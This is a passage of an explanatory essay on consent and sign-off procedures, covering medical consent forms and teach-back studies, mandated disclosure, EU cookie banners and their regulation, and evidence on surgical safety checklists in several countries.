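The signature may have some value of its own. In an experiment published in 2008, doctors explained an endoscopy (an examination with a camera on a tube) to 37 patients and also asked about half of them, chosen at random, to sign a form. More than 80% of each group thought signing helped empower the patient, though most also thought it mainly protected the hospital and the doctor. Signing was favoured by 78% of those who had signed and 47% of those who hadn't. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so that difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not test whether signing made patients read or think more carefully.

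One patient told the interviewers for *The consent process* that the form was the hospital's "get out of jail free card". *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* cites earlier findings that 46% of patients thought the main function of consent was to protect hospitals from lawsuits, and 68% thought it let doctors take control.

The length of research forms lends some support to the cynical view. Forms for the large COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words, which would take about 34 minutes to read at an average adult pace. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) blame the length on sponsors, research sites and review boards worrying too much about legal protection. Many boards require standard passages, which averaged 463 words in earlier studies and which nobody has tested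 on readers. Boards also have a practical reason to focus on the form, because they can inspect it in advance but can't inspect the conversation.

The people who draft consent forms have little reason to shorten them. Adding a warning costs the sponsor almost nothing, while leaving one out might lose a lawsuit. Participants then have more to read. Emanuel and colleagues rewrote a 21-page form from a stroke-prevention trial with 2,366 participants in 14 pages, which saved about 14 minutes of reading. If every participant had read the original in full, the difference would have come to about 550 hours. Surgical forms, by contrast, can contain too little information. *True consent* reports an audit of American hospital forms in which most did not list the specific benefits or possible complications of the operation. Such a form can protect a hospital only to the extent that courts accept the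 signature as a substitute for disclosure, which would be symbolic compliance.

### Does mandated disclosure fail in general?

Informed consent is one of many rules that require one party to inform another before a decision. Lenders must explain loans, websites must explain tracking, and sellers must disclose defects. Meisel and Roth observed that such rules regulate how people decide but leave the decision to them.

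The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure rarely works. It requires lawmakers to choose the right information, disclosers to present it clearly, and recipients to read, understand and use it. Recipients get too many disclosures, each with too much information, so ignoring most of them is sensible. Simpler wording helps little, in their view, because a mortgage or a cancer treatment is still complicated. Lawmakers keep passing such rules because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people, and when one disclosure fails they tend to require another. The rules may also shield companies and take the place of more effective regulation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people want advice, such as a knowledgeable person's recommendation, more than data.

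Critics have disputed both the test and the conclusion. Richard Craswell replied in 2013 that some disclosures are meant to change how sellers behave, and may do so even if few buyers read them. Ryan Bubb, reviewing the book in 2015, argued that the failure of badly designed disclosures doesn't show how well better ones could work. Some disclosures do have an effect. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse found in 2011 that payday borrowers who saw how their fees would add up in dollars borrowed about 11% less over the next four months. But the evidence for one often-cited success has weakened. A 2003 study credited hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with reducing food poisoning, but a 2019 reanalysis attributed the apparent improvement to the end of a salmonella outbreak.

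For medical consent, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is stronger against the form than against the duty to inform. A patient can ask her surgeon questions, which she can't do with a loan document, and a surgeon who must describe a risk aloud may reconsider taking it. The patient is also entitled to know what someone proposes to do to her body, even if knowing never changes her decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about simplification are easier to test, because researchers can rewrite a form and measure what readers learn from it.

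### What has improved understanding

Emanuel and colleagues ran such a test. They randomly gave 334 American adults, none of them patients, one of three consent forms for the same stroke trial. The long form was the original. The medium and short forms used plainer language, tables and timelines, and the short one was based on a summary template from the FDA. Everyone then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

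| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Estimated reading time | 31 minutes | 17½ minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form answered about two more questions correctly than readers of the long one, and spent a little over half as much time reading. The test came straight after the reading, so forgetting can't explain the long form's poor result. The short form did no better than the long one, perhaps because it left out too much. Nearly everyone felt well informed, including readers of the long form, most of whom couldn't name the most common risk. Asking patients whether they feel informed is therefore a weak check of whether they are. The participants were healthy, knew the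 researchers would test them and had no conversation with a doctor, so the medium form's benefit for real patients could be smaller or larger.

Earlier trials of better forms had mixed results. Nishimura and colleagues pooled randomised trials of consent to research and found that improved forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations. That would be an enormous gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the individual trials. Only 41% of the improved forms produced a statistically significant gain, and many raised scores by a few percentage points or less. Longer conversations raised understanding by 0.53 standard deviations on average, and half of those trials found a significant improvement. In one, a telephone call from a cancer nurse raised patients' scores from 66% to 83%. In another, an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor raised scores from 60% to 63%, which could have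 been chance. Videos and computer presentations had no reliable effect overall.

Language models now make it easy to simplify a consent form, but nobody has yet shown that patients understand the simplified forms better. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms from 15 academic medical centres from above twelfth grade to about ninth grade. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality* (2026), ChatGPT lowered the reading level of plastic surgery forms by about three grades. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (2025) reports on the use of ChatGPT-4o to simplify liver surgery forms from seven Korean institutions. Readability scores improved, but liver specialists rated the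 descriptions of risk lower than those in the original forms. Newer models may lose less detail, but readability formulas cannot detect such losses.

Doctors can also ask the patient to explain the operation back to them, a method called repeat-back or teach-back. A doctor might say that she wants to be sure she has explained things well, ask the patient to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives in his own words, and then correct any mistakes. This should reveal more than the usual "What questions do you have?", which a confused patient can answer with "none".

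Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010) reported the largest surgical test of repeat-back in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*. They randomly assigned 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals to a computer-based consent process with or without repeat-back. In the repeat-back group, nobody could sign until the patient had satisfactorily expressed the key points, according to *Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent*, a later analysis of the same trial. Those patients scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, against 68.2% for the others, and the process took 2.6 minutes longer. The difference in scores was statistically significant but amounted to less than one extra correct answer on a test of about 25 questions. It was largest, at 5.7 points, for patients having an operation to clear the main artery in the neck.

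The gain may have been small partly because both groups used the same consent software, which had raised scores from 50% to 60% in a smaller, non-randomised study described in *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*. Even patients who had to explain the operation before signing got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. In a more intensive method described by Seely and colleagues, patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-question test, received corrections, and then discussed the subject with a nurse by telephone. They knew more than a comparison group when they entered hospital, and still did six months after the operation.

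Sudore and colleagues (2006), in *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, repeated the explanation until participants understood it. They were recruiting for a study of forms for end-of-life wishes, and the 204 participants were aged 50 or over, 40% of them with limited literacy. A researcher read a simple consent form aloud, asked seven questions, explained whatever the person had got wrong, and asked again. Only 28% answered everything correctly the first time, but 80% had done so after the second round and 98% by the end.

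The first figure sounds worse than it is, because people who answered each question correctly 83% of the time would get all seven right only about 27% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The last figure probably overstates how well the method works, since people who hear the same questions again can learn the answers without understanding much more. The study also had no comparison group, and a study of forms is easier to explain than an operation. But the procedure has an advantage over a better form, because the researcher finds out who has misunderstood, and what, before anyone signs.

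Doctors may believe they already use teach-back to confirm that patients understand. In a 2019 study that Seely and colleagues describe, medical residents thought they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

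## Did cookie banners give people a real choice?

Websites ask for consent far more often than surgeons do. They store small files called cookies in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a user logged in, while others let advertisers track people across sites. In the European Union, a site needs permission for the second kind and usually asks for it with a banner. Visitors answer within seconds, and experiments show that their answer depends heavily on which buttons the site displays and which boxes the site has already ticked.

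### Why every site asks

In 2009 the EU amended its ePrivacy Directive to require sites to give users clear information and get their consent before storing anything on their devices, unless the service strictly needs it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, raised the standard in May 2018. Consent now requires "a clear affirmative act" and must be free, informed and specific to a purpose.

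Consent is specific, so accepting a newspaper's cookies doesn't cover a shoe shop's. A browser could send its user's choice to sites automatically, but EU law doesn't require sites to follow it. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) recounts that some browsers added a "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years ago, and the advertising industry ignored it.

The share of popular European sites showing a consent notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,000 of these notices and found that only about 4% let visitors refuse or select cookies on the first screen. Most of the others offered a single button, such as "OK". The researchers thought the vast majority of the notices probably broke the law.

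### Ticked and unticked boxes

Utz and colleagues then ran three experiments on a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. They showed each of 82,890 visitors one version of a notice and recorded what the visitor clicked.

The first experiment varied the notice's position. In the bottom left corner, where it tended to cover the text, 37% of visitors responded to it, compared with 3% for a bar across the top. In the third experiment, changing the wording from "uses cookies" to "collects your data" and adding or removing a link to the privacy policy made little difference.

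The second experiment varied the choices. Some visitors saw only an "Accept" button, others saw "Accept" and "Decline", and others saw a box for each purpose or each outside company. In some versions the site had highlighted "Accept" or ticked the boxes in advance. On the notice with a box for each purpose, among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.2% accepted when the boxes started empty and 84% when they started ticked. Most of them had evidently submitted whatever the site had filled in. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not amount to consent.

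The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since the experiment covered one site and about 85% of its visitors normally left within ten seconds. But Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other sites, gave the researchers records from 2,000 sites that showed a similar pattern, with 6% acceptance when the boxes were empty and 99% when they were ticked. Those sites chose their own designs, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

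In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on the notice said they did so because it annoyed them. When asked what would happen if they declined, 28 of 94 respondents expected to lose access to the site. Fewer than 1% of eligible visitors responded, so these proportions are unreliable, but someone who accepts because she expects to be shut out hasn't made a free choice.

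### Banners in everyday browsing

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) analyzed the choices that 563 American adults made across many sites after agreeing to install a Chrome extension. The extension showed its own banner, in one of six randomly chosen designs, in place of any banner the site had. Where it could, it passed the user's answer on to the site, so the choices had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, from Facebook to little-known shops, and then browsed as usual for a week.

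The neutral design had equally visible buttons to accept all cookies, reject all cookies or open the settings. Another design moved the reject button into the settings. The table gives the estimated share of each response.

| | Assigned sites, reject visible | Assigned sites, reject hidden | Own browsing, reject visible | Own browsing, reject hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all | 65% | 73% | 61% | 66% |
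| Rejected all | 24% | 6% | 14% | 5% |
| Closed the banner | 8% | 12% | 22% | 24% |
| Accepted some | 3% | 9% | 3% | 5% |

Opening the settings took about four extra seconds, and that was enough to stop most people who would otherwise have refused cookies. Hiding the accept button had as large an effect, cutting acceptance by 46 percentage points on the assigned sites and 43 in ordinary browsing. In ordinary browsing, most users who saw the banner without a visible accept button closed it instead of looking for the button. Changing the order or colour of the buttons moved acceptance by less than four points.

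Many users dismissed the banner without answering, and many of them probably misunderstood what that did. In a survey at the end, 52% of participants thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, and 22% thought it meant accepting them. American sites normally treat closing the banner as acceptance.

The researchers also tested whether frequent requests change people's answers. Half the participants saw a banner at most every ten minutes, which meant banners appeared on 53% of the sites they visited. The other half saw one at most every hour, on 30% of sites. The two groups' choices did not detectably differ. Habituation could still affect choices, because both groups saw many banners during the study and had seen others for years before it. The share of banners that participants closed rose by about two percentage points a day over the week, but that may be because they lost interest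 in the study.

### How many people want to be tracked?

The Austrian privacy group noyb claims that only 3% to 10% of people want online tracking, and that manipulative banners push consent as high as 90%. But Farronato and colleagues found that more than 60% accepted all cookies even without manipulation. Both groups can be reporting honestly, because researchers have asked different questions.

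"Accept all" covers useful cookies as well as advertising ones. When participants in the American experiment chose among categories, 83% of their choices allowed cookies for preferences and functions, but only 7% allowed cookies for selecting and delivering advertisements. Few participants chose by category, so those who did may not be typical. But a 2017 survey cited by Utz and colleagues also found that only about 3% would accept marketing cookies.

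People's choices also depend on how much effort each option takes. A visitor who doesn't care about tracking will leave an unticked box as it is, and will press "Accept" if that is the quickest way to the page. On the German site, more visitors accepted than declined when the banner had two buttons, but almost nobody ticked every box when it had checkboxes. Both groups came from the same public, so their views on tracking can hardly explain the difference.

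People also accept cookies for reasons other than wanting them. In the American survey, 39% of those who had accepted said they did so because they trusted the site, 22% for convenience and 18% to make the site work. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the experiment at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked whether some people accept because they fear that refusing will make a site less convenient. The sample may also lean towards acceptance, since everyone in it was willing to let researchers monitor their browsing.

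People also answer differently when the alternatives change. In noyb's *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025), about two in ten people agreed to companies collecting and analysing their data when asked openly, which is already twice the top of noyb's 3% to 10% range. Nine in ten consented when the only alternative was to pay, though no one had to pay real money. When the study added a third option, advertising without tracking, seven in ten chose it. The evidence suggests that few people want advertisers to track them, but many will put up with it to read a page.

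### One choice instead of fifty

In ordinary browsing, participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site had shown a banner, they would have spent about six and a half minutes a week answering banners, time worth roughly $4 at the average American wage.

Farronato and colleagues built a model to compare this cost with the benefit of deciding separately for each site. They sorted users into acceptors, rejectors and "discerners", who mildly favour accepting but are more willing to adjust the settings. They used people's choices to estimate how much each group valued each option, then converted these values into dollars using the time an extra click takes and the participants' incomes. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows in the table are meaningful.

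| Estimated benefit per user, dollars a week | Average | Acceptors (45%) | Rejectors (18%) | Discerners (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject hidden, closing means yes (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| All options visible, closing means no (EU norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| All options visible, closing means yes | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| The same, and users know what closing means | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
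| One choice in the browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Redesigning the usual American banner is worth 62 cents a week to the average user. Replacing it with a single choice in the browser is worth $4.60 a week, nearly all of it from saved time. Even the discerners gain more from the saved time than they lose by giving every site the same answer. In the survey, 62% of participants preferred a tool that would answer banners for them, and 13% preferred to answer site by site.

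The estimate of time saved is probably too high, because sites often remember an answer and don't ask again the next week. But the browser would keep its advantage even after a big correction. The researchers calculate that the best banner would match it only if users answered each one in 0.64 seconds. By the same arithmetic, one choice in the browser would still be slightly better if only one site in ten asked again.

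The model's finding that acceptance is the better default is much less secure. Among site-by-site designs, treating a closed banner as a yes beats treating it as a no because most users would rather accept, but the average gain is only seven cents a week. Rejectors lose about a dollar each, while the others gain around 30 cents. The result could reverse if fear of losing access inflated the number of acceptances even slightly. The paper's description of the model also swaps the share of people who thought closing the banner meant yes with the share who thought it meant no. If the calculation contains the same error, it could matter for a gap this small.

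There is also a legal and moral objection to accepting cookies by default. Someone who closes a banner hasn't clearly agreed to anything, so EU law wouldn't count it as consent, no matter how many other users like cookies. The default may save the average person some trouble, but the site can't claim that each person chose it.

The model's browser option also depends on the assumptions that the browser asks a neutral question, every user answers it and every site obeys. Jin points out that sites might identify users by other means or show new pop-ups, as happened after Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking. A browser maker could also manipulate the question. Like a standing permission given to an AI agent, a single choice saves time, but a careless answer does more harm.

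### When the asker profits from a yes

With cookie consent, the party seeking approval controls more of the process than in most sign-offs. GAO's fictitious device company had to satisfy review boards that set their own questions and could demand more documents. A website writes the request, picks which answers to display, decides what closing the banner means and keeps the record. If it sells targeted advertising, it also earns money when users agree. Bielova (2022) observes in *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns* that the GDPR's broad requirements leave site owners plenty of room to test different banners on their users. "Dark patterns" are designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

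A website can test several versions of its cookie banner on thousands of visitors and keep the one that gets the most approvals. Hospitals also write their own consent forms, but they can't easily test them this way. When a site can, a rising approval rate may only mean that its designers are getting better at obtaining approval. More attentive users would help somewhat, but they would still have to search for a hidden reject button on every site.

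### The EU's attempt to move the question

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving cookie consent into the browser. Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws, would have required sites to respect a yes or no that the user's software sent automatically. Users could still have made different choices for different sites and purposes. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the duty on sites would have begun after two years, and larger browser makers would have had four years to build the necessary settings. News media would have been exempt. Several American states already require companies to respect a simpler signal, Global Privacy Control, which users send to refuse the sale or sharing of their data.

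Google and advertising groups opposed the change. A consultancy working for Google estimated that consent rates would fall by at least 60% to 65%, and that European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in revenue from advertising. It based the forecast on Apple's rule for apps. Google also argued that quality media would suffer. noyb replied that Google was wrong to treat the signal as a "kill switch" for all advertising, because the proposal exempted media and users could still consent to tracking by individual sites. But the exemption might not fully protect publishers, because the price of an ad on a news page can depend on data collected elsewhere.

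Google's forecast is hard to reconcile with the American experiment. In the model of Farronato and colleagues, acceptors and discerners together make up 82% of users, and both groups would tell their browsers to accept everything. If Europeans did the same, advertisers would have little to fear. A collapse in consent would suggest that many people accept cookies today because of how sites ask. But some users might also refuse everything in the browser and forget about sites they would have accepted. The German experiment suggests that the browser's wording and defaults would strongly affect the result.

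Many national governments were also concerned that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's likely effects, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). In June 2026 the Council, which represents the governments, removed Article 88b from its draft after opposition from Germany, France and Poland. In September, nineteen consumer groups, digital rights groups and other organisations asked for the article to be restored, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*.

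On 21 October, the Council agreed a negotiating position that omits the browser signal. Among the main changes listed by Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, sites would need no consent for six purposes, including measuring advertisements matched to the page rather than the reader. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. The Council's June draft had set the wait at six months, and Germany wanted three, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

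How long a site waits to ask again after a refusal matters because it can keep asking until the user accepts. Suppose a user wants to refuse but accepts one time in five, by mistake or out of impatience. With a six-month wait, the site can ask twice in a year and has a 36% chance of getting a yes. The chance rises to 49% with a four-month wait, which allows three requests, and to 59% with a three-month wait, which allows four.

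The exemptions would remove some banners, but sites would still design the rest. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that.

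## Why did surgical checklists work in some hospitals and not in others?

A surgical safety checklist requires the team to stop and confirm certain facts aloud before the operation goes on. Hospitals around the world adopted the same short list after 2009, when a study in eight cities reported that deaths had fallen by almost half. Ontario then made its hospitals publish how often they used the list. They reported nearly perfect use, but surgery became little or no safer. The two main reasons are probably that teams often skip items they record as done, and that the first study likely overstated how many deaths a checklist can prevent where care is already good.

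### Three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical checklist in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the 19 items, which the surgical team goes through at three points.

| Pause | Who speaks | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | Identity, operation, site and consent; mark on the site; allergies; breathing risks; a working blood-oxygen monitor; readiness for heavy bleeding |
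| Time out, before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and operation again; what might go wrong; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | The nurse, then also the surgeon and anaesthetist | Name of the operation; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment faults; concerns for recovery |

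The checklist is a group sign-off, but it can work without anyone refusing to approve the operation. If the team discovers at the time out that nobody has given the antibiotics, the anaesthetist gives them and the operation goes ahead a little later. Other items may help only indirectly. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the WHO project, has argued that people who say their names at the start are more willing to speak up when something goes wrong.

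### Eight hospitals in 2009

Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any major complication fell from 11% to 7%. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its managers. The researchers told the leaders where care was falling short, and staff learned the checklist from lectures, written materials or direct guidance.

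The study compared the same operating rooms before and after the checklist was introduced, with no comparison group of hospitals that went without it, so any other improvement during that time would have looked like an effect of the checklist. A gradual trend is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because the study took less than a year and the mix of patients hardly changed. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff who know they are being studied can be more careful even when no observer is present.

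The figure for deaths is uncertain because it is based on about 58 deaths before the checklist and 31 after. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The fall in complications there, from 10.3% to 7.1%, was too large to be explained by chance.

Results at individual hospitals give some idea of how the checklist worked. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because there were fewer infections. Across the other hospitals, complications fell from about 10% to 7%. A hospital in a rich country was already taking all six measured safety steps in 94% of operations, and that figure didn't change, but its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team's conversations, which the researchers couldn't measure,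 may have caused this fall, or it may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

### Ontario's mandate

From July 2010, the Ontario health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often their teams used the checklist. A coordinator, often a nurse working in the room, decided after each operation whether the team had completed it. Hospitals reported compliance of 92% to 100%, according to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*.

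*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by the Toronto surgeon David Urbach and his colleagues, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after. The last two rows of the table come from MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
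| Deaths, adjusted for risk | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, adjusted for risk | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Readmission within a month | 3.11% | 3.14% |
| Emergency department visit within a month | 10.44% | 10.55% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, while six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) also found no improvement in children's surgery, with complications in about 4% of cases both before and after checklists were introduced.

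The adult study's results allow for a modest benefit from the mandate. If the small drop in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives saved in three months. The margin of error for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving of deaths reported in 2009, at least for the checklist as Ontario's teams used it.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of research on medical error, wrote an editorial to accompany the study. He thought the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used", according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* Ticking a box protects nobody unless someone performs the action, and he argued that whoever keeps the record will tick every box if the hospital requires it. He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their list had not adapted it.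 According to MDedge's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, he added that three months was probably too short to see an effect even if teams had used the list fully. Other critics complained that hospitals had handed out educational material without formal training.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that few of their critics had considered whether the early results were too good to be true. The checklist's items together could not have halved deaths, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent fewer than half. Ontario's hospitals had also required some of the items, such as marking the surgical site, for years.

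### What the records leave out

Nobody observed Ontario's operating rooms for the study, so Leape inferred what happened there from research elsewhere, which supports him well. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) examined 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checklist every time, but observers found that no team had completed it and that the average team covered four of the 13 items.

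British hospitals had similar trouble. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) describes 294 operations in five hospitals where the list was compulsory. Teams attempted the time out in 87% of operations and covered all the required information in 48%. They attempted the sign out in only 9%, perhaps because it comes when people are clearing up and leaving. The share of time outs that covered everything ranged from 15% to 83% between hospitals. Surgical specialty made no difference to how often teams attempted the time out or sign out. The hospital's habits therefore seem to matter more than the kind of surgery.

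Researchers can now use recordings instead of sending observers. The OR Black Box records video, sound and equipment data in operating rooms, so researchers can replay a pause and check each item against the patient's file. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings with files for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The files showed 89% of the items as complete, but teams had spoken only 47% of them aloud at the right time. The table gives the number of operations for some of the 28 items.

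| Item | Spoken on video | Ticked in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign in | 45 | 39 |
| Known allergies | 37 | 40 |
| Surgeon's expected difficulties | 31 | 41 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Equipment problems | 3 | 40 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |

Six of the files also had the opposite error, omitting an identity check that the team had made. In 31 of the operations, the nurse had ticked the same twelve sign-in items, including several that hardly anyone had mentioned. The nurse seems to have ticked all twelve out of habit rather than reporting on each one separately.

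Møller and colleagues counted an item as missed if nobody said it aloud at the right time, so the gap doesn't mean that teams neglected half their safety work. Staff counted the instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify, and they sometimes checked the anaesthetic machine and the oxygen monitor without saying so. A silent check can still catch a fault, but the rest of the team learns nothing from it. The median time out lasted about 42 seconds.

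*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same gap in 212 blood vessel procedures at a Belgian centre. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but recordings showed that they completed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or finish it properly. They may have been relying on many years of uneventful operations, or their juniors may have been reluctant to insist. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) notes that teams in the study who used a screen completed fewer items than those who used paper, but communicated about equally well.

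The largest set of recordings comes from seven North American teaching hospitals. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, analysed 7,243 operations and found a time out in 98.4% of them. A hospital that counted only whether the time out took place would have reported excellent compliance. But teams covered only about a quarter of the prompts during the time out, and on average a quarter of the staff in the room carried on with other things. Teams that introduced themselves covered 31% of the prompts, compared with 19% for the others. Introductions may encourage people to talk, but teams that take the checklist seriously probably both introduce themselves and cover more prompts.

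Teodor Grantcharov co-wrote the Danish and North American studies and founded the company that sells the recording system, so he has an interest in showing that paper records are unreliable. The observers in Britain and at the American children's hospital reached the same conclusion without using his system.

### Programmes with more preparation

Lack of time alone can't explain Ontario's result at three months. Haynes and colleagues began counting results in the first week of checklist use and still found large improvements, and a Norwegian trial found them within ten months. However, a whole province may need longer than a few operating rooms with a committed leader.

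The Norwegian trial is also the best test of the suspicion that the early results came from weak study designs. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* describes how Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in 2009 and 2010. They adapted it to Norwegian practice and taught it with standard lectures. They drew lots for the specialties' starting order and added a new one every three to four weeks, so a general improvement at the hospitals would also have appeared in specialties that had not yet started.

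Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. In 820 of the 3,083 later operations, the team skipped some or all of it. With those included, the rate was 12.4%, as Haugen (2018) reported. By subtraction, about 15% of patients in the 820 operations had complications. That is still well below 19.9%, so full completion can't account for the entire improvement. Using part of the list may have helped. The mix of operations also changed, with orthopaedics rising from 33% to 55%. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty and other risks, but the trial staggered the checklist's introduction across only five groups, so chance could have affected the result more than one would expect with thousands of patients. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could also have been due to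 chance.

*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, 2019), a later analysis of the same trial, linked the benefit to particular actions. Teams using the checklist were more likely to give antibiotics before the first cut and to keep patients warm, both of which help prevent infections.

Norwegian nurses recorded full completion in 73% of operations, far below the figures from Ontario. They too were reporting on their own teams, but evidently felt free to record incomplete checklists. Ontario's hospitals had to publish their figures, which gave them a reason to avoid low ones. A hospital reporting 98% compliance could therefore be using the checklist less well than one reporting 73%.

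The US Department of Veterans Affairs went further with training. Its hospitals prepared for about two months, then closed their operating rooms for a day so that whole teams could learn to hold briefings and challenge one another. Coaching continued for a year. Julia Neily and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), compared 74 hospitals that had taken part with 34 that hadn't yet. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others, so the full 18% can't be credited to the training.

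In South Carolina, hospitals could join a voluntary programme that helped them adapt the checklist and try it with a small group before using it more widely. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and others, 2017) found that between 2010 and 2013, deaths after surgery fell in the fourteen hospitals that completed the programme and rose slightly in the rest of the state. Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay and others, 2019) found that deaths among surgical patients fell fastest in those years, with no similar change among other patients.

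| Place | Deaths before | Deaths after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2007–2008 | 1.5% | 0.8% | None |
| Norway, 2009–2010 | 1.6% | 1.0% | Specialties that started later |
| South Carolina, 2010 and 2013 | 3.38% | 2.84% | Other hospitals, 3.50% to 3.71% |
| Scotland, 2000 and 2014 | 0.76% | 0.46% | Patients without surgery |
| Ontario, around 2010 | 0.71% | 0.65% | None |

These results suggest that preparation helps, but they don't separate its effect from other causes. Hospitals that volunteer for a demanding programme and finish it probably have managers who care about safety in other ways too. Scotland's programme also included other measures to reduce surgical harm. The veterans' hospitals provide the strongest evidence for training, although they weren't randomly assigned to it.

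MDedge reports that 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist. But a hospital could presumably say so after a lecture or a mailing, which is much less than closing the operating rooms for a day. Local adaptation isn't sufficient either. The Copenhagen department had rewritten the WHO list to suit its own work, and its teams still left out half the items.

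Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the mandate was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals achieved with the checklist. The comparison is rough because, as Gawande and other critics objected, the Ontario study included few high-risk operations and relied on administrative records, which can miss complications. But a reminder to give antibiotics can't do much in a hospital that nearly always gives them, so the benefit would have been limited even if every team had used the list perfectly.

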